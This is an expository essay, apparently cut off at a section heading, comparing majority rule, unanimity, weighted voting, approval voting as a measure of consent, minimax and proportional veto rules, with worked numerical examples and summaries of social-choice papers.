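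The gap between majority rule and unanimity depends on how popular proposals tend to be. If each voter has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, a voter gets their way about 90% of the time under majority rule but only 69% of the time under unanimity, because a single objector often blocks a proposal the others support. If each voter has a 10% chance of supporting it, both rules reject nearly everything, so each voter gets their way about 90% of the time under either.

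*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a general version of the theorem, in which majority rule maximises the sum of members' chances of getting their way whatever the probabilities, even if their votes are linked. The assumptions of equal chances and independent votes ensure that this benefit is spread evenly. Hyland, in *Majority rule*, describes a group of Reds and Blues who always vote against each other. If there are three Reds and two Blues, the Reds always get their way under majority rule and the Blues never do, so members get their way 60% of the time on average. Under unanimity nothing passes, and if each side is equally likely to be the one in favour, everyone gets their way half the time. Majority rule has the higher average, but the Blues would be foolish to choose it because they do better under unanimity.

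Kelsen argued that as few people as possible should live under laws against their will, which is close to maximising the number of people who get their way. Prasad, in *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule*, nevertheless classes the Rae-Taylor theorem as the utilitarian defence of majority rule, and lists maximising the number of self-determined voters as a separate, contractarian defence. With two options, both defences can rest on the number of people who get their way.

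### May's theorem and the status quo

The American mathematician Kenneth May had already defended majority rule in 1952 by its properties. As Hyland explains, May's theorem shows that for two options it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: the rule always returns a winner or a tie.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the two options alike.
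- Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied and one voter switches sides, the option that gained the vote wins.

Anonymity implies that only the number of votes for each option can matter. Neutrality then requires a tie when the numbers are equal, since otherwise the rule would favour one option. Positive responsiveness implies that one extra vote breaks the tie, and that further votes for the same option cannot undo its win. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

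Unanimity violates neutrality. With five voters, someone who opposes a proposal is certain to get their way, while someone who supports it gets their way only if the other four agree, which happens one time in 16 when votes are random. The overall figure of 0.53125 averages these two probabilities, so it doesn't show the difference between them. Supermajority requirements short of unanimity have a weaker form of the same bias. Hyland notes that when a proposal needs 75% of the votes, 26% of the voters can defeat the other 74%.

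Rae's criticism of unanimity starts from this bias towards the status quo. If one voter blocks a change that the other four want, the four go on living under arrangements they have not agreed to. Rae (1975) called consensual decision "logically unattainable". He argued that people cannot avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others, so neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible.

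One reply comes from Buchanan and Tullock's account of compensation. If the four gain more from the change than the fifth loses, they can pay the fifth to agree. If they cannot afford to, the change was not worth making. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke harms nearby residents. Everyone could agree to a scheme that taxed the residents to compensate the factory's owners for installing a smoke filter.

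In that scheme, though, the people breathing the smoke pay for the filter. If the law had given them a right to clean air, the factory would have had to pay them for permission to pollute. Either bargain might lead to the same filter, but the starting point determines who pays for it. Compensation could let a group escape a bad status quo under unanimity, but it does not answer the complaint that unanimity protects whoever the status quo favours. The bargaining may also fail. Buchanan concedes in *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?* that a unanimity rule gives people strong incentives to waste effort on strategy.

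Another reply is to require unanimity only for choosing the constitution and to let the constitution set lower thresholds for everything else. This removes each person's veto over everyday decisions, but Rae's problem still applies to the choice of constitution. Until everyone agrees on one, people live under an arrangement that not all of them have accepted. Buchanan and Tullock recognise that a rule for choosing rules would itself need a rule, and so on without end. They set the question aside and assume unanimity at the constitutional stage.

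A rule can also favour the status quo while looking like majority rule. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, Vermeule (2005) distinguishes a majority of those voting from a majority of all members. Suppose a body has 100 members, of whom 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 are absent. The proposal passes if it needs a majority of the votes cast, or even two thirds of them. It fails if it needs a majority of all members, because each absence then has the effect of a no vote.

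Even a neutral rule settles only the question put to voters. Hyland imagines a government that asks the public whether to spend a £100 million surplus on health care or on cutting the tax on alcohol. A majority can choose one, but perhaps everyone would rather split the money. With three or more options, it is also less clear what getting your way means. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025), in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, found that when all votes count equally, plurality gives a voter the best chance of getting their top choice, yet a plurality winner can be most voters' last choice.

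### When some voters have more at stake

A voter's stake is the difference in utility between getting their way and not getting it. If every voter has the same stake *s*, and *Y* voters support a proposal while *N* oppose it, passing the proposal changes total welfare by *s*(*Y* − *N*). This is positive exactly when supporters outnumber opponents, so the option most voters want also has the higher total welfare.

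Now suppose 60 voters would each gain 1 unit from a proposal and 40 would each lose 3. The proposal wins by 60 votes to 40 but lowers total welfare by 60 units. With the same 60 to 40 split, the majority and the welfare standard agree as long as the average opponent loses less than 1.5 times what the average supporter gains.

We can learn very little from a vote count about which case we are in. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Charles Manski shows that the count still puts limits on a proposal's welfare if we know average welfare under the status quo, all utilities lie within a known range and everyone has to vote. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, the status quo averages 0.5 and 60% vote for the proposal. The proposal's average welfare could be as high as 1, if the supporters rise to 1 and the opponents already have 1 and lose almost nothing.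 It could be as low as 0.1, if the opponents fall from 1 to 0 and the supporters gain almost nothing.

Unanimity would have stopped the proposal that leaves each of the 40 voters 3 units worse off, because it lets anyone who would lose from a proposal block it, however small the loss. It would also stop a proposal that gave 99 people 3 units each and left one person 1 unit worse off, unless the 99 paid that person to consent.

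One repair is to give people votes in proportion to their stakes. Under a weighted majority rule, each voter has a weight, and a proposal passes if its supporters have more total weight than its opponents. The proof of the Rae-Taylor theorem still works with weights in place of people. The side with more weight always wins, so the rule maximises the sum of each voter's weight times their chance of getting their way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* credits the French economist Marc Fleurbaey with making the weights proportional to the utility at stake, in work published in 2008. The weighted sum then measures total expected utility. In the example, the 60 supporters have a weight of 1 each and the 40 opponents have a weight of 3 each, so the proposal fails by 120 to 60.

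The weights are hard to find because stakes change from one proposal to the next, and members asked how much they had at stake would all have a reason to exaggerate. Hyland adds that strong feelings may come from a failure to think seriously about the alternative, in which case extra votes would reward thoughtlessness. Weighted votes also violate anonymity and the widely held principle of one person, one vote. They are easier to defend when differences in stakes are visible, as when delegates represent districts of different sizes.

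If nobody can observe stakes, majority rule may be the best rule available. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, study choices between two options where people do not yet know which they will prefer, and the situation favours neither option nor any person. Among rules that treat voters alike and give them no reason to misrepresent their preferences, whatever others do, majority rule gives the highest expected utility in many such situations. It may not when people's preferences are linked. For instance, if the smaller side cares far more than the larger whenever a vote is close, tossing a coin after close votes would give everyone higher expected utility in advance than letting the majority win.

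### Letting people stay at home

Another repair keeps votes equal and relies on people's decisions about whether to vote. In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) model a large election between two candidates in which voting is voluntary and takes some effort. A person votes only if this effort is less than their stake multiplied by the chance that their vote will decide the result. In a large electorate that chance is tiny, so only people for whom voting takes very little effort vote. Someone with three times the stake will put up with three times the effort, which makes them about three times as likely to vote. The votes for each side therefore tend to reflect its total stake and not just its number of supporters.

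Suppose 60% of a large electorate have a stake of 1 each and 40% have a stake of 3. The minority wins because its total stake is twice the majority's. Even a group of 10% can defeat the other 90% if its members care more than nine times as much. A vote for the side that is behind is more likely to be decisive, which encourages that side to turn out and narrows the gap, but this cannot change the winner. If the side with more at stake were behind, its supporters would have both the larger total stake and the better chance of casting a decisive vote, so they would cast more votes than the other side and could not be behind. As the electorate grows, the probability that the candidate with the higher total welfare wins approaches 1.

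Compulsory voting would remove this effect, and requiring a supermajority distorts it. Krishna and Morgan found that when a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, the rule acts as though opponents' utilities counted four times as much as supporters', rather than twice as much, as one might expect. This is because the requirement also makes each vote against the proposal more likely to decide the result, so more opponents vote. Voluntary voting thus strengthens the rule's bias towards the status quo.

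The result depends on people voting only to change the outcome. In the model, the share of people who vote shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, even though the number of voters keeps rising. In many national elections a large share of the public votes, so many people must have other reasons to vote, such as a sense of duty. If these people vote whatever their stakes, the outcome moves closer to a plain headcount. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allow for more uncertainty about the size of the electorate and show that the candidate with less total welfare can win unless the distributions of stakes, voting costs and electorate size meet certain conditions.

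The 2012 model also assumes that the difficulty of voting is unrelated to a person's stake or which side they are on. Turnout depends on how much people care relative to how difficult it is for them to vote. If the people with the most to lose from a proposal are also the least able to take time off work, they will vote less than their stakes warrant, and the proposal may pass because they stayed at home.

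## Approval voting as a count of consent

With three or more options, supporters of consent and supporters of majority preference may have to choose different voting rules. In *Rational group decision-making*, a talk based on his paper about majority rule, Prasad (2019) sides with consent. He treats each candidate as a contract and an approval as a voter's willingness to sign it. In his view, the contract that the largest number of voters would sign should win, and approval voting selects it if voters approve exactly the contracts they would sign.

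In Prasad's example, three friends are choosing a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would agree to either. The third, who may be a vegetarian, will agree only to cheese. A majority prefers pepperoni, but only two friends would agree to it, while all three would agree to cheese. Options A and B in the example with 100 voters have the same structure, with 55 voters in place of the two friends.

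Preference and consent may also have diverged in a real election. *Is the Condorcet Winner the True Compromise?*, a blog post in favour of approval voting, describes a 1985 election at the Institute of Management Sciences that collected both approvals and rankings. The approval winner had 1,038 approvals and a rival had 908. Head-to-head, the rival apparently led by only one vote, 901 to 900, with 27 voters expressing no preference. According to the post, however, the approval winner and the Condorcet winner are generally the same person.

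### Polls of Republican voters in 2015 and 2016

Prasad's main political evidence comes from polls of Republican voters by NBC News and the Wall Street Journal, before the party nominated Donald Trump for president in 2016. The pollsters asked voters who their first choice was and which candidates they would be willing to support. From July 2015 onwards, Trump led on first choices, usually with between 20% and 30%, but he never led on willingness to support. In the last two polls before he secured the nomination, he came fourth of four candidates on willingness to support in March and tied for last of three in April.

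Although Trump came last, most Republican primary voters in the April poll were open to supporting him. According to The Hill's *Poll*, 61% could see themselves supporting him and 38% could not. He was the first choice of 40%, against 35% for Ted Cruz and 24% for John Kasich.

The polls are good evidence that plurality can favour a candidate with intense but narrow support when many candidates run. They are weaker evidence that consent is a better standard than majority preference, because Trump did badly by both. The Kasich campaign's *New NBC/WSJ Poll Shows Kasich Making Huge National Gains* (2016), a press release about the March poll, reports that Cruz and Kasich each led Trump by 57% to 40% in head-to-head questions, so Trump would also have lost under Condorcet's method. The respondents also had no election to influence, so they had little reason to hide their willingness to support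 a rival of their favourite, whereas on a real approval ballot they would have had a reason to hide it.

### Four arguments for majority rule

In *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule*, Prasad takes four standard arguments for majority rule between two options and extends each to many options by counting approvals. The arguments concern fairness, accuracy, utility and self-determination, and they depend on different assumptions about what a mark on the ballot means.

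The fairness argument is May's theorem. Prasad requires May's four conditions and also the independence of irrelevant alternatives. By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet all five for every possible set of rankings, so Prasad looks for the rule that meets them for the widest range of preferences. He finds that this rule is a version of approval voting that treats the ballot as a complete statement of the voter's preferences, so a voter who marks two candidates counts as indifferent between them.

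The accuracy argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose voters face a question with a true answer, each is right more often than not, and they judge independently and vote honestly. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. The argument extends naturally to many candidates if voters judge separately whether each one is fit for office. If each of 101 voters is right 60% of the time, a majority has about a 98% chance of approving any given fit candidate and the same chance of rejecting any given unfit one. This does not show that the best of several fit candidates is likely to win.

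The jury theorem also assumes that marks express judgements about a fact, while under the contract they express decisions to sign. The vegetarian who refuses pepperoni is deciding what to eat and has not made a mistake about the pizza. Prasad runs into this difficulty with Rousseau's general will. He is right that whether a law conforms to it is a yes-or-no question about one law, not a comparison between laws. But Rousseau's citizens are judging what the general will is, so their votes fit the jury theorem better than the contract.

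The utility argument is the Rae-Taylor theorem, which counts how many people get their way. It extends easily to approval voting if voters get their way whenever a candidate they approve wins. If this is worth 1 to every voter and any other result is worth 0, the number of approvals is the total welfare, and approval voting maximises it by definition. This is a strong assumption. In the 100-voter example, it changes the total utilities to 55 for A, 100 for B and 45 for C, and the 45 voters who get 10 from C and 5 from B now get 1 from either.

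The argument from self-determination uses the same count, but as a measure of consent rather than welfare. Its aim is close to Kelsen's, and the approval winner achieves it by maximising the number of people who consent to the outcome. This requires consent to be all or nothing and voters' marks to report it truthfully. In the talk, Prasad adds a statistical argument that describes the same count in another way. If each voter is represented by the set of candidates they approve, the approval winner belongs to the most sets and is in that sense the most central candidate. This avoids the usual assumption that candidates and voters lie along a line from left to right.

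So only the fairness and accuracy arguments give reasons for approval voting that don't already assume that the number of approvals is what matters.

### Does an approval ballot express a whole preference?

The voting theorist Jameson Quinn objected that the fairness argument rests on redefining approval voting so that ballots fully express what voters prefer. Quinn argued that Prasad needs this assumption only to make approval voting fit Arrow's conditions, and that if the conditions do not fit a voting method without such an assumption, theorists should find new conditions.

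Prasad replied that he was arguing from his opponents' premises, roughly the assumptions of Arrow and of William Riker, a political scientist who argued against populist ideas of democracy. He said that even these assumptions lead to approval voting as a form of majority rule. He hoped to discuss rules outside Arrow's framework in a later draft.

The reply explains why Prasad made the assumption, but the assumption has a cost for his larger case. Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, study voters who really do sort candidates into two groups and are indifferent within each group. They require a group ranking that meets four conditions:

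- The group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how voters compare those two.
- It does not matter which voter holds which preferences.
- If everyone is indifferent between two candidates, so is the group.
- If everyone prefers one candidate to another, so does the group.

Ranking candidates by their number of approvals is the only method that meets all four conditions. Arrow's theorem does not apply here because the theorem assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order.

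For these voters, however, approval voting and majority preference always agree. When we compare two candidates, anyone who approves both or neither is indifferent and doesn't affect the result, so the candidate with more approvals is the one more voters prefer. Majority preferences therefore cannot form a cycle, because they follow the order of the approval totals.

If we read the friends' ballots in this way, the two who marked both pizzas are indifferent between them, and cheese beats pepperoni by one vote to none. Cheese is then the majority choice among those with a preference, so the example no longer separates consent from preference. If the two friends do prefer pepperoni, the example still separates the two, but the theorem does not apply to these friends.

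Theorists who start from different assumptions about voters' preferences have reached the opposite conclusion to Prasad's. In *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) describe their earlier work on a similar question, in which they looked for the rule that meets a list of fairness conditions in the widest range of cases. They arrived at Condorcet's method, assuming that no voter is ever indifferent between two candidates and that only rankings count. Approval voting fails the second requirement, so which rule comes out best depends heavily on the choice of assumptions.

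Even when every voter sorts the candidates into good and bad, the result fails if the group's verdict must also have only those two levels. Suppose one voter approves only P and another approves only R. P and R tie for the lead, so the group rates them good and Q bad. If the first voter comes to approve R as well, R leads alone with two approvals, and the group now rates P bad along with Q, although neither voter has changed their mind about P or Q. Maniquet and Mongin prove that if the group's verdict has only two levels, dictatorship is the only method that meets Arrow's conditions.

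### What the ballot theorems show

Much of the enthusiasm for approval voting goes back to Brams and Fishburn's 1978 paper *Approval Voting*, which compares all the systems in which people vote once, without ranking, for some permitted number of candidates. For a voter who sorts candidates into good and bad, the only sensible approval ballot marks all the good ones. No other ballot ever gives this voter a better result, whatever other people do. If all voters sort candidates this way, approval voting always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one.

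None of the other systems guarantees this. Suppose that of 21 voters, one likes only P, ten like only Q and ten like both P and R. P has 11 approvals, and Q and R have 10 each. Under plurality, if eight of the voters who like both P and R vote for P and two vote for R, then Q wins with 10 votes to P's 9.

The guarantee disappears when voters have three or more levels of preference. With three, a voter must decide whether to mark the middle level. With four, even marking a first and third choice but not the second can be a reasonable strategy. Brams and Fishburn show that none of these systems can then rule out insincere voting, though approval voting does so in more cases than any other.

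In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List use May's conditions to show how much the choice of voting rule depends on the ballot. They first assume that each voter may name only one option. Plurality is then the only rule that meets these conditions. If another rule let P win with fewer votes than Q, swapping their totals should make Q win, because the rule treats options alike. But P would have gained votes at Q's expense, so P should win alone, which is a contradiction.

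This defence of plurality applies even when the winner is most voters' last choice. The ballots don't record last choices, so no condition on how to count the ballots can prevent such a result.

When voters may mark any number of options, May's conditions no longer pick out one rule. They allow approval voting, but also a rule that splits each person's vote, so that someone who marks two options gives each half a vote. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) discusses a family of rules in which a mark's weight can depend on how many options the voter marks. To exclude rules whose weights vary in this way, Goodin and List strengthen anonymity. They picture a separate ballot box for each option, with the slips shuffled in each box, so nobody can tell which marks came from the same person.

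The contract gives a good reason to accept this stronger condition, because a person's signature on one contract should not count for less when that person is willing to sign another. But it does not show why voters should have approval ballots. Goodin and List say explicitly that their argument for either rule depends on which ballot the group uses.

Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, remove that limitation. They let ballots be rankings, scores, marks or anything else, and impose three main conditions:

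- If two separate electorates both elect a candidate, they also elect that candidate when they vote together.
- The rule is biased towards no candidate and no voter.
- Adding a single voter never replaces all the previous winners.

Any rule that meets these conditions works as though each voter endorsed some candidates and the candidate with the most endorsements won. Plurality and approval voting both fit this description. To single out approval voting, Ceron and Gonzalez also require that one voter can always cancel out another's ballot, and that a voter who can endorse a set of candidates can also endorse any subset of it.

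The Borda count and score voting fail only the condition about adding a single voter. Suppose P leads Q by 3 points under score voting. One more voter, who gives Q 10 points and P none, makes Q the sole winner. Under approval voting a lead is at least one whole vote, so the extra voter can at most bring Q level with P. Ceron and Gonzalez regard the condition as a democratic safeguard against one person overruling a majority. Someone who wants to maximise welfare would reject it, because a person with 10 units at stake should be able to overturn a lead of 3. The theorem therefore helps show where consent and welfare conflict, but it can't settle which a voting rule should maximise.

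The proof also leaves open what an endorsement means. In it, the candidates a voter endorses are those who would win if nobody else voted. Ceron and Gonzalez mention that voters could instead grade candidates from 0 to 10, with any grade above 6 counted as an approval. Somebody would have to choose that threshold, and a different one could produce a different winner.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the 100 voters choosing between A, B and C all use the same threshold, and each approves every option whose utility reaches it. As before, the utilities of A, B and C are 6, 5 and 3 for each of the 55 voters, and 0, 5 and 10 for each of the other 45.

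| Threshold | Approvals for A | Approvals for B | Approvals for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 100 | 45 | B |
| 5.5 | 55 | 0 | 45 | A |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 45 | C |

Every option can win at some approval threshold, even if how much each person likes each option stays the same. B goes from unanimous approval to none when the threshold rises from 4 to 5.5. At a threshold of 7, approval voting elects the option with the greatest total welfare, although 55 people approve of no option.

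The same freedom exists when voters set their own thresholds. *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (Brams and Sanver 2005) gives an example with seven voters. Three rank the candidates P, Q, R, two rank them Q, R, P and two rank them R, Q, P. Q is the Condorcet winner, and P loses both head-to-head votes. If everyone marks only their first choice, P wins with three approvals. If the three who rank P first also mark Q, Q wins with five. If instead the two who rank Q first also mark R, and everyone else marks only their first choice, R wins with four. In each case, every voter who marks a candidate also marks everyone they like better.

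Brams and Sanver defend this range of possible winners, which critics such as Donald Saari had called a vice. They argue that a voter who finds only one candidate acceptable differs from a voter with the same ranking who finds all but one acceptable, and that elections should respond to the difference. In their view, voters' judgements of who is acceptable should take precedence over whether a candidate is the Condorcet or Borda winner.

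This is a good defence if voters draw their lines at the value of a real default outcome. In the 100-voter example the no-agreement level is 4, so a threshold of 4 has a justification that 5.5 and 7 lack, and a supporter of consent can say that B ought to win. In an election for public office, however, there may be no realistic prospect of leaving the office empty. Voters then have no default outcome to compare the candidates with, so they must supply their own standard, and two people who like a candidate equally may reasonably differ on whether to approve of that candidate.

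### Voting for whatever beats the expected result

Voters who want to influence the result have a practical way to choose a threshold. The common advice is to work out how good you expect the result to be and approve every candidate who is better than that. The reasoning starts from the fact that an extra mark matters only when it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Let *u*(*X*) be your utility if candidate *X* wins, and let *q*(*X*, *Y*) be the chance that your mark for *X* makes *X* win instead of *Y*. The expected benefit of marking *X* is then the sum over all rivals *Y* of

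*q*(*X*, *Y*) × [*u*(*X*) − *u*(*Y*)].

If the chance of a close race with each rival is proportional to that rival's chance *p*(*Y*) of winning, the sum is positive exactly when *u*(*X*) is greater than the utility you expect from the election, which is the average of all the candidates' utilities weighted by their chances of winning. The proportionality is a simplification, and a voter who knows which two candidates are in a close race should give the most weight to those two.

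Suppose everyone in the 100-voter example thinks A has a 50% chance of winning, B 20% and C 30%. The expected result is worth 4.9 to each of the 55 and 4 to each of the 45. The 55 approve A and B, the 45 approve B and C, and B wins with 100 approvals. Now suppose everyone puts the chances at 60%, 20% and 20%. The expected result is worth 5.2 to each of the 55 and 3 to each of the 45. The 55 approve only A, the 45 still approve B and C, and A wins with 55 approvals to 45 each for B and C. The 55 would still consent to B over no decision, but they no longer approve it because they expect a better result.

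Voters can also approve a candidate they would never consent to. If your no-agreement level is 4 and you expect a result worth 2, the advice is to approve a candidate worth 3. Your approval then means only that you prefer this candidate to the result you expect.

Brams and Fishburn report Kiewiet's estimates for the 1968 US presidential election, which show how far strategy could change approval totals. Kiewiet used a post-election survey in which people rated their feelings towards the candidates on a 100-point scale. When he assigned approvals mainly by how warmly people felt, Richard Nixon had 69.8% approval, Hubert Humphrey 60.8% and George Wallace 21.3%.

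Kiewiet then assumed that voters knew Wallace could not win. Supporters of Nixon and Humphrey would not mark each other's candidate, and Wallace's supporters would add whichever of the two they rated higher, however low the rating. This gave Nixon 53.4%, Humphrey 46.6% and Wallace 21.3%. Nixon won either way, but his apparent consent fell from more than two thirds to just over half, though nobody's opinion of him had changed. Both sets of figures depend on Kiewiet's rules for turning ratings into marks, since nobody cast an approval ballot.

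Changing how votes are counted would not remove the incentive entirely. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if a rule nearly always produces a clear winner and never rewards strategic voting, its result can depend only on voters' rankings. The line between approved and unapproved candidates is extra information, so approval voting must sometimes reward people for moving it. How often people would move it is an empirical question. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey of approval-based elections, notes that voters' strategies in an experiment could differ substantially from those in theoretical analysis.

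When voters approve strategically, approval voting can still elect the candidate a majority prefers. Brams and Sanver show that a sole Condorcet winner can always be elected by a stable set of ballots, meaning one that no group of voters could change together to get a result they all prefer. In the 100-voter example this candidate is A. If the 55 voters who prefer A mark only A, the other 45 cannot defeat it, and the 55 do not want to. B wins only if at least 11 of the 55 also mark B, although each of those 11 would prefer A to win.

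### When a losing option drops out

Prasad argues that approval voting avoids Condorcet's paradox partly because it satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is correct if each voter's approval threshold is fixed, because removing a losing candidate then changes nobody's marks for the others, and the winner still has the most approvals. But if voters follow the advice to approve every candidate they prefer to the expected result, their thresholds depend on who is running.

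Suppose each of the 100 voters thinks all the options are equally likely to win and approves every option at least as good as the average. The average is about 4.7 for the 55, so they approve A and B. It is 5 for the 45, so they approve B and C. B wins with 100 approvals. If C, which lost, drops out, the average becomes 5.5 for the 55 and 2.5 for the 45. The 55 now approve only A, the 45 approve only B, and A wins by 55 to 45.

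This holds however voters set their thresholds. When only two candidates are left, marking both or neither has no effect, so anyone who prefers one and wants to influence the result marks only that one. Approval voting then becomes majority rule. So if it had elected someone other than the Condorcet winner, removing every candidate except those two changes the result.

Condorcet's cycle returns in the same way. If approval voting elects X in the example with three voters, Z beats X by two votes to one once Y is removed. Whichever candidate wins, removing one of the losers makes the winner lose to the other. Approval totals avoid the cycle for any one set of ballots, but the ballots change when a candidate leaves.

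A supporter of consent can reply that people who treat candidates as contracts should not vote like this, since withdrawing one contract does not make another unacceptable. But people often consider the alternatives when deciding whether to sign. A worker might accept a job when it is the only offer and refuse it when a better one is likely. If voters decide in the same way, their approval thresholds can change with the set of candidates even when every voter is honest.

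Fixed thresholds can also require a majority to give up its first choice. If cheese and pepperoni are the only pizzas on the menu, the two friends who prefer pepperoni must still mark both, which leaves the choice to the third. Friends may well do this for one another, but voters in a contested election have less reason to.

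## Why no proof ties consent to one voting rule

Approval voting treats a voter as objecting to an option when its utility to them is below their threshold. Theorists have also defined objections without a threshold. For example, a voter might object to an option because they prefer a rival or because they rank it near the bottom. Each definition gives "maximise consent" an exact meaning, and different definitions lead to different voting rules.

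The 100-voter example shows how much these rules can differ. For 55 of the voters, options A, B and C have utilities of 6, 5 and 3. For the other 45, the utilities are 0, 5 and 10. Every voter gets 4 if the group makes no decision.

### The smallest majority against the winner

Suppose anyone may propose replacing a group's chosen option with a rival. We can measure the opposition to the chosen option by the largest number of voters who prefer any single rival to it. Minimax, also called Simpson's rule, elects the option with the least opposition by this measure.

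| Option | Voters who prefer A | Voters who prefer B | Voters who prefer C | Largest opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 55 | – | 45 | 55 |
| C | 55 | 55 | – | 55 |

Minimax elects A. It always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because every other option has a majority against it. B loses even though all 100 voters accept it, because minimax counts the 55 voters' mild preference for A as an objection to B.

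When there is no Condorcet winner, the result can look even less like consent. *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* (2011) gives an example in which the minimax winner loses to every other option. In a simple case, 21 voters rank four options. Ten put W first and the other 11 put it last. Seven voters rank the other three options X, Y, Z, seven rank them Y, Z, X and seven rank them Z, X, Y. W loses to each of the others by 11 to 10, while X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 14 to 7. Minimax elects W because its worst defeat is the narrowest, although most voters rank it last.

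*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) describes this weakness in general terms. Minimax elects any option that a majority ranks first. But if a majority ranks a group of options above all the others and disagrees on which is best, minimax may elect an option outside the group.

### Requiring more votes for a change

We can also call an outcome stable if no group above a certain size would agree to replace it with a particular rival. In the example, only A is stable if a simple majority can make a change. If a change needs 64% of the votes, all three options are stable, because none faces opposition from more than 55 voters. A higher requirement makes it easier to find a stable option, but it may leave several to choose from.

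The majority required for a change may have to be very large to guarantee that at least one option is stable whatever voters prefer. Suppose there are ten options, and for each of them more than 90% of voters prefer some rival. If you start with any option and keep moving to the rival that those voters prefer, you must return to an option you have already visited within ten steps. Fewer than 10% of voters disagree with each step, so at least one voter agrees with every step in the loop. That voter would have to prefer an option to itself, which is impossible. So with ten options, at least one is stable if a change needs more than 90% of the votes. With *m* options the figure is (*m* − 1)/*m*. For three options that is two thirds, and Condorcet's cycle shows that no lower figure would guarantee a stable option.

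The economists Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found a much lower figure for electorates without deep divisions. In the simplest version of their model, each policy is a point in a space, with one dimension for taxes, say, and another for defence. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. The ideal points must also cluster around a single centre in a log-concave pattern, such as the normal distribution. Caplin and Nalebuff proved that the average of all the ideal points is then stable under a 64% rule, however many dimensions there are.

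When voters choose between the average and a rival policy, those who prefer the rival are on its side of the boundary halfway between the two. They are therefore on the rival's side of a parallel boundary through the average. If the distribution of voters is log-concave, at most 1 − 1/*e* of them, or about 63.2%, can be on one side of any boundary through the average. If they are spread evenly over a triangle, the limit is five ninths, or about 55.6%.

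The result can fail when voters form separate camps. If 70 of 100 voters have their ideal point at 0 on a line and the other 30 have theirs at 10, the average is 3, but 70% of the voters prefer 0. Even when the assumptions hold, other policies may also be stable, and the average policy may not be on the ballot. The theorem shows that stability does not require unanimity, but it does not determine which policy should win.

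A newer result replaces the single winner with a shortlist. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, explain a proof by Song, Nguyen and Lin that every election has a shortlist of at most five candidates such that, for each candidate left off, fewer than half the voters prefer that candidate to everyone on it. In Condorcet's cycle, a shortlist of X and Y is enough, because only one voter in three prefers Z to both. A group that needs one winner must still choose from the shortlist.

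### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

People who associate consent with the right to refuse may prefer to start from vetoes. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces this approach to a procedure that Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter suggests one option, the group adds the status quo to the list, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least. One option remains, and it is nobody's least favourite, but which option remains can depend on the order of the turns.

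Hervé Moulin solved this problem in 1981 by giving vetoes to groups in proportion to their size. Roughly, a group with 30% of the voters can veto 30% of the options. To be exact, with *n* voters and *m* options, a group *T* blocks an option if there is a set *S* of options that every member of the group prefers to it, and

|*T*|/*n* > 1 − |*S*|/*m*,

where |*T*| and |*S*| are the numbers of voters and options in the two sets. *$k$-Approval Veto* (2025) states the condition in this form. The options that no group blocks make up the proportional veto core.

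In the 100-voter example, a group needs more than a third of the voters to veto one option and more than two thirds to veto two. The 55 can veto C, and the 45 can veto A. Blocking B would take two vetoes, because nobody prefers more than one option to it. Neither group is large enough for that, so the core contains only B. This argument does not use the no-agreement level, unlike the case for B under approval voting.

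Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option. He also proved that if vetoes depend only on a group's size and some option must always survive, no other way of distributing vetoes gives a smaller core. The core is therefore the natural rule for anyone who thinks groups should have as much power to refuse as possible. Whether they should may depend on what the voters are choosing. Ianovski and Kondratev discuss an example in which 60 people rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, so the core contains only *b*. They suggest that *b* would be a good meeting time, since most people could presumably attend, but that as president *b* would face constant challenges from 60% of the public.

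The core also often fails to pick one winner. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when voters rank the options at random, the average share of options in the core approaches half as the electorate grows.

A more serious difficulty is that the core depends on which options are listed. Suppose we add a variant of A to the 100-voter example, and everyone ranks it just below A. With four options, the 55 can veto two, so they block B and C. The 45 can still veto only one, so they block the new option but not A. The core now contains only A, although nobody has changed their opinion of A, B or C.

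Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) face this difficulty in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, where the task is to choose a written statement that people with different views can share. Computer programs can generate an almost unlimited number of statements, so there is no natural list of them. They let each group veto a share of the statements, with each statement weighted by how likely the program is to generate it.

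Chooi and colleagues argue that their veto method finds common ground better than a Condorcet method does. If a program produces neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults to a minority 1% of the time, a small minority can veto the insults. The Condorcet method they criticise would choose an insult if a slight majority preferred it to the neutral summaries. Counting similar options separately protects the minority here, although it harmed the minority in the example with two versions of A. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept how the statements are generated, so their method needs some agreement before the vetoes begin.

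### When vetoes elect an option nobody accepts

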